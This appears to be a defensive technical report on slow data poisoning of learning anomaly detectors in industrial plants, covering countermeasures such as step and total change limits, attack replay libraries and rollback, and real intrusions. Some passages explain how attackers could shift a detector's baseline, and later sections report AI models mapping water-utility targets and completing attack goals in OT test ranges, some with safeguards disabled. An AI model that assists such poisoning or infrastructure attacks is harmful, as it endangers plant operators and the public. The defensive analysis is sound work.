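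Quarantining data delays the model's response to real changes in the plant. If a change in operation raises the tank's level by 1 mm a week, a four-week quarantine leaves the expected level at least 4 mm behind. Genuine readings can then rise only 16 mm above their new average before the detector raises a false alarm. An adversary who knows when checks are scheduled might restore the true signal for each one, which is a reason to make some checks unannounced.

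Data provenance is a record of where each reading came from: the instrument, its last calibration, the route to the historian and any later corrections. Once someone discovers that a sensor was compromised, engineers can use this record to find every training set that contains the sensor's readings and every model trained on them. The record can't establish that a reading is true, because a compromised sensor can produce false readings with a flawless record. As a more basic precaution, CISA and its partners recommend knowing where the training data are stored and controlling who can change them.

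*METANOIA* describes a system that uses provenance to decide what a model should remember. It monitors computers, using logs of which programs start other programs, read or write files, and connect to the network. Its safeguard against learning malicious behaviour works as follows:

1. Every network connection starts with a suspicion score of 1, and every program and file with a score of 0.
2. When data or control passes from one item to another, the receiving item takes the higher of their two scores, multiplied by 0.95.
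3. In each 15-minute window, the system picks out items involved in events with unusually high reconstruction error.
4. Unusual items that score below 0.5 enter the rehearsal pool, which the model revisits. The others go to a further check, which either raises an alert or discards them.

An item linked to a network connection only through a long chain of events has a low score. If each transfer multiplies the score by 0.95, it falls below 0.5 after 14 transfers.

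The tests used six recordings of computer activity that included staged attacks. In five, no attack-related item entered the pool. In the sixth, 12 of the pool's 1,504 items were attack-related. The logs in that recording lacked events in which one program starts another, so suspicion could not spread properly.

The evidence that this prevents poisoning is weaker. When the researchers switched off the suspicion scores, average precision fell from 0.43 to 0.10, so false alarms became far more common. But recall was 1.00 without the scores and 0.95 with them, so removing them did not make the detector miss attacks. The paper also reports good detection after attack data entered the training set, but gives no figures. It describes the model as training on all the data in the window during an update, so a suspicious item kept out of the pool might still influence the model.

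An industrial version could give a high starting score to sensors in unguarded places. If the tank's only level sensor is in such a place, though, the detector could never learn from new level readings. The original system has a milder form of this problem. Legitimate programs that constantly use the network stay suspicious, so the system doesn't remember them and may keep flagging them. It also assumes attackers can't alter the logs, but an attacker who controls a sensor can put false readings straight into the historian.

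### Fitting the model

ANTIDOTE, the sturdier traffic detector that came out of the Abilene experiments, relies on robust statistics. These are methods whose results change little when a minority of the data is corrupt. Ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance, which squares each record's distance from the average, so a few extreme records can dominate the result. ANTIDOTE looks instead for directions with a large median absolute deviation:

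$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,\big|x_i - \operatorname{median}_j(x_j)\big|.$$

In the earlier two-link network, the links have variances of 100 and 25. If an adversary adds 30 units to a tenth of the records on the second link, its variance rises to 106 and PCA keeps that link instead of the first. If the original traffic follows a bell curve, the second link's median absolute deviation rises only from 3.4 to 3.9. This is still below the first link's 6.7, so the robust method correctly keeps the first link.

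ANTIDOTE also sets its detection threshold using a distribution in which large residuals are more common than ordinary PCA assumes, and it estimates that distribution's centre and spread from medians. In the researchers' tests, poisoning distorted the ordinary PCA model considerably but had little effect on ANTIDOTE's robust model. Under attack, ANTIDOTE kept a better balance between missed floods and false alarms than ordinary PCA did.

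That result depends on clean data forming the majority, as they did on Abilene, where the adversary's traffic was mixed with everyone else's. A hijacked level sensor supplies no clean readings. If it reports 520 mm all week, the average and the median are both 520 mm. Robust statistics therefore suit a plant that pools data from many sources, but they do little to protect a model of one compromised sensor. They can also give too little weight to genuine but rare conditions. A cleaning cycle that makes up 2% of the records hardly affects a median, so the detector may flag it every time.

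A plant can run two different detectors so that an adversary has to deceive both at once. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on artificial sine waves with two autoencoders, one examining two readings at a time and the other 22, either of which could raise an alert. The table shows how many poisoning samples the interpolation attack needed for two sizes of target attack.

| Detector | Magnitude 0.4 | Magnitude 0.5 |
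|---|---|---|
| Two readings at a time | 5 | 8 |
| 22 readings at a time | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

A magnitude of 0.5 is half the waves' range. The original training set was as long as ten poisoning samples, so the attacker needed more than six times as much false data as genuine data. The second detector made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

This is a single test with one attack method. Kravchik and colleagues printed the same figures in their 2022 paper and left the idea for further study. They did not report the pair's false alarm rate. Because either detector can raise an alert, that rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates, or 1% of windows if each detector's rate is 0.5%. Lower thresholds and longer stretches of readings also made most of the group's attacks harder but, like the pair, failed to stop some attacks.

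### Limiting each step and the total

Before a new model replaces the old one, the plant can measure how much it has changed. Let $c_0$ be the tank's expected level in a frozen reference model, a copy of a trusted earlier model that the plant never updates. If $c_k$ is the expected level after update $k$, the engineers can set two limits:

$$|c_k-c_{k-1}|\le s \quad\text{(each step)}, \qquad |c_k-c_0|\le T \quad\text{(total change)}.$$

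Suppose $s$ is 6 mm, $T$ is 30 mm, and an adversary moves the expected level by 5 mm at each of ten updates.

| Update | Expected level | Change in this step | Total change | 6 mm step limit | 30 mm total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | 530 mm | 5 mm | 30 mm | Passes | Passes |
| 7 | 535 mm | 5 mm | 35 mm | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 550 mm | 5 mm | 50 mm | Passes | Fails |

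With only the step limit, all ten updates pass, and another ten could follow. The total limit stops the seventh update, and the plant keeps the sixth model. Every step is the same size, so only the comparison with the frozen model reveals a problem.

The total limit also fixes the highest reading that the detector can ever come to accept:

$$c_0+T+\tau = 500+30+20 = 550\text{ mm}.$$

A false report of 580 mm will therefore always raise an alert, but one of 545 mm may not. Engineers should base the limit on which readings would be dangerous, and a tank with little room for error may need a limit well below 30 mm.

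Legitimate wear breaks the same limit eventually. If wear raises the readings by 1 mm between weekly updates, the total reaches 30 mm after 30 weeks, and the 31st update fails although nobody has attacked the plant. Rejecting every later update would leave the detector further and further behind, so the engineers need a verified reset:

1. Pause automatic updates and keep the last approved model in use.
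2. Compare the sensor with an independent measurement, such as a dipstick reading.
3. If the sensor is wrong, clean or recalibrate it, discard the affected readings, and return to the old reference model.
4. If the tank's level really has changed, train a new reference model on readings taken while the sensor was known to be accurate, and start counting the total from zero.

The verification is essential because, if software adopted the current model as the new reference whenever the limit was reached, an adversary could move the expected level 30 mm, wait for the reset, and move it another 30 mm. The limit would then cap the change between resets but not the total change.

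These checks take staff time. At a drift of 1 mm a week, each sensor needs a check about every seven months, so a plant with 200 sensors needs more than 300 checks a year. A looser limit would reduce the work but allow more poisoning. Wear also makes the protection uneven. If it has already raised the expected level by 25 mm, an adversary can raise it only 5 mm more before reaching the limit but can lower it by 55 mm. If a falsely low reading is more dangerous, the engineers could set a tighter limit in that direction.

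A neural network has no single centre to measure. Comparing its parameters with those of the reference model is a poor substitute, because a small change in parameters can alter the response to one particular pattern a great deal, while a large change may leave most responses as they were. It makes more sense to run both models on the same set $S$ of stored recordings and compare their residuals $r$:

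$$\Delta_k=\max_{x\in S}\,|r_k(x)-r_0(x)|.$$

This works only for patterns in the recordings. A poisoned network might treat everything in $S$ as before and still accept a target attack that is not in $S$. The output limit on Kravchik and colleagues' autoencoder is a cruder total limit, but it covers every input.

### Replaying known attacks before approval

A library of attacks fills part of the gap in the stored recordings. It might include staged attacks like those recorded at SWaT, simulated attacks, and past incidents at the plant. Before a new model goes into use, it must flag every attack in the library without flagging normal recordings. Without the second requirement, a model that flagged everything would pass.

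Suppose the tank's library contains a false report of 580 mm. The original model flags it because the residual is 80 mm, which exceeds the 20 mm threshold by a margin of 60 mm. If each poisoned update moves the expected level by 5 mm, the model passes this test after 11 updates and fails after the twelfth, when the poisoning is complete. Engineers who record the margin as well as the result would see the margin shrink from 60 mm to 55, then 50, and could investigate within a few weeks.

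A library covers only the attacks someone has recorded or thought of, and a white-box attacker could choose a target outside it. Testing a neural network on falsely high tank levels, for example, reveals little about how it will treat falsely low ones. Engineers must also keep the library current. If the plant raises the tank's normal level to 580 mm, the old attack becomes an ordinary reading, and every good update will fail until they remove that attack from the library.

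CISA and its partners recommend that operators test any AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that don't run the plant, possibly with real hardware attached, and only then in production. These tests can reveal that a model responds too slowly or conflicts with other equipment, but they will reveal poisoning only if the test data include something the poisoned model handles wrongly.

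Someone also has to approve the results. If a plant has 20 detectors that update weekly and each review takes half an hour, that is ten hours of review a week, and an engineer who almost never finds a problem may stop looking carefully. One compromise is to approve updates automatically until the model has used half its total limit. In the wear example, this would mean 15 automatic updates before an engineer looked at the sensor's history.

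### Recovering from a bad update

Rollback means undoing an update by putting an earlier version of the model back into use, which is possible only if the plant has kept that version. A versioned model is stored with everything needed to explain or reproduce it: the parameters, the thresholds, the acceptance rule and a list of the training data.

Slow poisoning makes it hard to know which version to restore. Suppose the plant keeps only its last four models and discovers the 5 mm steps after the tenth update. The oldest stored model, from the seventh update, has an expected level of 535 mm, so every stored version is poisoned. A plant that also keeps one version from each quarter, or the frozen reference model, has a trustworthy version to restore. Running the same recording through each stored version can show roughly when the shift began.

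After restoring the model, engineers must also remove the false readings from the training archive and any replay store, or the next update will start to bring the shift back. Provenance records help with this. They must also fix the sensor, or the poisoning will resume. Meanwhile, the restored model may be months out of date and raise false alarms about legitimate changes since then.

The evidence for rollback comes from Pawlak and colleagues' work on image classifiers and from Kloft and Laskov's proof for an attacker who controls only part of the data. Neither result covers a plant detector whose sensor an attacker fully controls.

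An attacker could also exploit the recovery procedure by tripping the total limit to stop a detector from updating or to force the plant back to an older, less accurate model. This is less damaging than hidden poisoning because the engineers know that something has happened. Still, it would be a mistake to fully automate rollback and then ignore how often it occurs.

For recovery in general, guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that owners define a known good state, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup, and log the inputs and outputs of AI components. Incident response plans should explain how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. The guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output by other means, including other instruments and their own senses.

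### What official guidance says about updating

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners treats drift mainly as a loss of accuracy caused by changes to production or by data that differ from the initial training set. It advises owners to set safe operating bounds that can reveal drift and model changes that affect safety, and it recommends the regular retraining and validation described earlier.

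The guidance deals with poisoning separately, recommending that owners protect their datasets against deliberate and accidental poisoning, include poisoning in their threat models, and monitor AI systems for attempts at manipulation. This advice is sensible, but the guidance doesn't explain how to screen the new data that it encourages plants to learn from, and it sets no limit on how far a series of updates may move a model. A plant could follow the advice on retraining and still use an acceptance rule that admits slow poisoning. The guidance also imposes no requirements.

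NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is also voluntary guidance. It lists poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks among the most widely studied and effective attacks, and is meant to give machine-learning and security specialists a common vocabulary. It covers machine learning in many fields, so a plant still has to work out how each attack would apply to its own sensors and update schedule.

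### Updating by hand, and safety systems that don't learn

Instead of letting a detector update automatically, engineers could retrain it only after planned maintenance, when technicians have just calibrated the sensors and can confirm what has changed. The adversary then gets fewer updates to exploit, and each set of new data has been checked independently of the detector. Between updates, however, the detector becomes outdated, as the frozen one at SWaT did. Manual updates therefore suit stable processes better than ones whose materials or operating conditions change every week.

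Some plants may not need a learning model for the task. CISA and its partners advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If a plant does use AI, they recommend setting thresholds below which it falls back to a system without AI, and having ways to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. A fixed alarm at 900 mm on the tank can't detect a subtle attack, but nobody can retrain it to accept 950 mm.

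The same reasoning applies more strongly to safety systems, which stop a process before it becomes dangerous. According to the guidance, large language models in particular are too unreliable to make safety decisions in a plant. A conventional safety system compares measurements with fixed limits, so poisoned training data can't shift those limits. An attacker could still reprogram the system or falsify its sensor readings, so it needs its own protection.

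Fixed limits of this kind stopped the simulated chemical plant of Kravchik and colleagues even when poisoning had kept the detector from raising an alarm. The attacker wanted these shutdowns, and an unplanned stop can be very expensive, but the limits still worked. In one attack, the plant stopped because a liquid level reached its limit, while the attacker had falsified a different measurement. If the safety system had relied on the falsified measurement, it might not have stopped the plant in time. The tank's high-level switch, which stops the pump, should therefore have its own sensor and wiring, separate from the level gauge that the controller and the detector use.

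## Has this happened in a real plant, and who could do it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of slow poisoning in an industrial plant. In the attacks that agencies and security companies described in 2025 and 2026, intruders changed passwords, altered controller programs and falsified operators' screens, but nobody reported a corrupted learning model.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Poisoned Data Can Trick AI*, computer scientists who study such attacks call data poisoning in physical infrastructure "rare", which is a judgement rather than a count. Their main example is a hypothetical attacker who uses a laser to teach a train station's cameras to report empty tracks as occupied. The security company Vectra AI says in its explainer *Data Poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

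### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

To discover slow poisoning, engineers would need earlier versions of the model, the data that trained each version, and independent measurements from the same period. Few plants probably keep all three. Engineers would also need a reason to look. If a poisoned detector missed an attack and a tank overflowed, investigators might conclude that the detector was just poor.

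Even a conspicuous attack can be hard to explain. Attackers struck Poland's energy sector in December 2025, and CERT Polska (2026), the country's computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson because they aimed only to destroy. The attackers shut down a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attack on this plant took more than three months to analyse, and the intruders had used a route not seen in any other known incident. The news site The Record quotes the team's appeal for reports of unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents, which is more than EU rules require. Slow poisoning, however, might not cause any failure to report until the target attack.

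Suppose ten plants had been poisoned, and each case had a 5% chance of discovery and publication. The chance of seeing no public report would be

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

With a hundred poisoned plants, the chance of seeing no reports would be below 1%. If these invented odds are roughly right, the lack of reports is evidence against a widespread practice, but only weak evidence against a handful of cases.

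### Deception without poisoning

Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded normal readings and played them back to the monitoring systems during the sabotage. A similar attack on the tank would replay Tuesday's readings on Wednesday while the water rises. The old readings would produce only small residuals, so the detector would raise no alert.

The detector's expected level and threshold are the same as on Tuesday, so it would work again as soon as the true readings returned. Even if the plant retrained on the replayed readings, the detector would mostly relearn Tuesday's normal behaviour. It might fall behind genuine drift, but it would not learn to accept an overflow.

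Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, older sabotage malware that corrupted calculations instead. Its core components date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and altered the output of engineering simulations, including calculations used in nuclear weapon design, without giving engineers any sign of a fault. It misled people who trusted the results rather than a model that learned from them, but similar tampering could poison a detector trained on simulated attacks, like the one Malikussaid and Sutiyo built around a digital twin.

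More recently, attackers have falsified operators' screens. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a US advisory about intruders who altered controller programs, manipulated the displayed data and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. A false number on a screen deceives the operator, but it can affect a detector's training only if it also enters the historian. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the affected sites had a learning detector.

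### How detectors in use are updated

A detector's exposure depends largely on what happens after its installation. Vendors can choose among several arrangements:

| Update arrangement | How false data could enter | Exposure to slow poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning for a fixed period, then no change | The attacker falsifies readings during that period | None, unless the plant repeats the learning period |
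| Continuous updating of the baseline | The detector accepts false readings as normal | Highest, especially with no limit on total change |
| Operator approval of each change | The operator mistakes a false change for a real one | Depends on what the operator checks |

No public source appears to count how many plants use each arrangement or compare the acceptance rules in commercial products. Some plant owners may not know what their own plants use. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and International Partners Issue Guidance for Secure AI in Infrastructure* notes that vendors increasingly build AI directly into industrial devices, so CISA and its partners tell operators to demand transparency about it.

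Slow poisoning through a sensor works only if the detector learns from process readings, keeps updating and accepts the false readings into its training data. A detector that learns only which devices communicate with each other can't learn from a false tank level.

Such detectors may still be uncommon. Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, told Rowe that AI adoption in industry was limited, although companies were integrating anomaly detection and predictive maintenance (*Principles for AI use in OT*). This is one executive's opinion, and it doesn't indicate how many of those detectors keep learning.

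### A survey of 101 studies

The research literature doesn't fill this gap. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies that use AI to detect attacks and 46 about attacks on AI. Of those 46, 15 concern poisoning, 20 evasion and 11 extraction, which means copying a model or inferring what was in its training data.

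Kim and colleagues say that model drift is traditionally considered benign, but warn that adversaries could exploit it for long-term poisoning in plants that use lifelong learning. They cite no study for that claim. The closest support in their review comes from three papers on retrained industrial detectors, two from Kravchik's group and one by Zhang and others that considers the same two attack methods. Most of the other poisoning papers cover backdoors or federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model and a dishonest participant can send corrupted updates.

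The review opens with Anthropic's November 2025 report that attackers had used its Claude model as a tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. This was a real incident, but it did not involve poisoning.

Kim and colleagues list the information they collected from each study, including the type of model, the attack and the dataset, but the list doesn't include whether any plant had used the model. They also included only open-access papers in English, so they may have missed relevant work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose paper is in the review, observe that real power grids rely mainly on physics-based algorithms rather than AI models, which suggests that at least one industry has limited exposure to such attacks.

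### What an attacker would need

An attacker who wanted to poison a detector slowly through a sensor would need four things:

- **Sensor access.** The attacker must control at least one relevant sensor, or its connection, throughout the poisoning.
- **Process knowledge.** The attacker must know which false readings would cause harm and how the controllers and other signals would respond.
- **Knowledge of the update rule.** The attacker must know, or be able to guess, which readings the detector accepts and how they change it.
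- **Time.** Access must last through many updates, despite maintenance and calibration.

Attackers have kept access to infrastructure networks for years. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* recounts a 2024 warning from CISA and the FBI that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had been inside US infrastructure networks, including those of water utilities, for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt operations in a crisis. Nothing indicates that the group targeted learning models, and access to a utility's network is not the same as control of its sensors.

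Process knowledge may be harder to obtain. Help Net Security contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors by forcing open the refrigeration valves that would flood them with liquid carbon dioxide. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its function for raising chlorine levels only added text to a file. An attacker poisoning a detector would need to understand the detector as well as the plant.

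Kravchik and colleagues use a tank overflow as their example, but simpler attacks can cause the same physical harm. Hammer recounts that in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

| What the attacker needs | Slow poisoning | Direct attack on an exposed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A sensor or its connection, over many updates | A connection, sometimes with a default or guessed password |
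| Process knowledge | Detailed | Little to cause disruption, much more to cause chosen damage |
| Knowledge of the detector | Its update rule, and ideally a working copy | None, if being noticed doesn't matter |
| Main benefit | The detector may not flag the later attack | Speed and simplicity |

Attackers often use the direct route. CISA saw them target more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). They changed controllers' passwords and network addresses. The results included boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

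### Does AI lower the skill required?

AI has already helped with parts of an attack on a utility. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes the industrial security company Dragos's analysis of an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claude identified an industrial gateway as a potentially critical target and looked for ways to reach it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no new industrial attack technique and no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

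In laboratory tests in 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI models only the boundaries of the networks in an isolated manufacturing testbed, and the models achieved all eight of the firm's attack objectives. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one run in which a model took about 16 minutes to break in from outside and start operating in the control zone. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and they had to wait for human approval before any physical action.

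*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital electricity substations. On tasks with a live simulated device, the strongest model, GPT-5.1, scored 60.1% with ordinary tools and 98.1% with tools built for industrial protocols. Newer models have overtaken it, so these scores probably underestimate what AI could do by late 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Earlier models failed on the ordinary computer steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that the simulated network was undefended and that the model started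 with access to it.

Planning an attack is a narrower skill. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems, and the best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* also reports that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

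None of these tests measured how much AI helps an unskilled person. A randomised trial with 157 participants, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, did measure this and found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but its tasks were general hacking rather than industrial attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI agents available by April 2026 had made cyberattacks much more accessible, even to people without special expertise.

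The newest AISI test also used a simulated office network rather than a plant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled broke into the well-protected network in every completed run. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

No published result shows an AI model poisoning a detector through retraining. AI that finds exposed controllers and writes working exploits would help a slow poisoner gain access, but it also makes direct attacks easier. It would give slow poisoning an advantage only if it also supplied the knowledge of the process and the detector that the attacker lacks, and the tests don't establish that it does.

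### Who might choose slow poisoning?

Slow poisoning would be a strange choice for most attackers. Criminals who want a ransom need the victim to notice, and groups seeking publicity can disrupt a water system through an exposed controller. An attacker who needs to stay hidden could replay normal readings or disable an alarm, neither of which depends on months of successful updates. Poisoning is also pointless if the plant has no detector that learns from new data, or if nobody could respond to the detector's alert in time to prevent the harm.

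The calculation could be different for a state preparing for a future conflict. It might have years of access, process engineers, and the resources to build a copy of the plant. Stuxnet and fast16 show that some attackers will invest heavily in sabotage that looks like normal operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports on an August 2026 advisory about attackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. US agencies believe the attackers are preparing for later disruption by studying the systems they can read. This could give them some of the knowledge that slow poisoning requires, although the advisory concerns controllers rather than learning models.

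An insider might need fewer resources. An engineer who maintains the detector may already know its acceptance rule, understand the process and have years of access to the training archive. Controls on outside connections would do little against that engineer, who might also approve the updates.

An attacker could also poison a detector unintentionally. If someone falsifies a level reading for months to hide theft or a fault, and the plant retrains on the accepted readings, the detector may learn the false pattern. The attacker wouldn't need to know the detector exists, but would have little control over what it learned.
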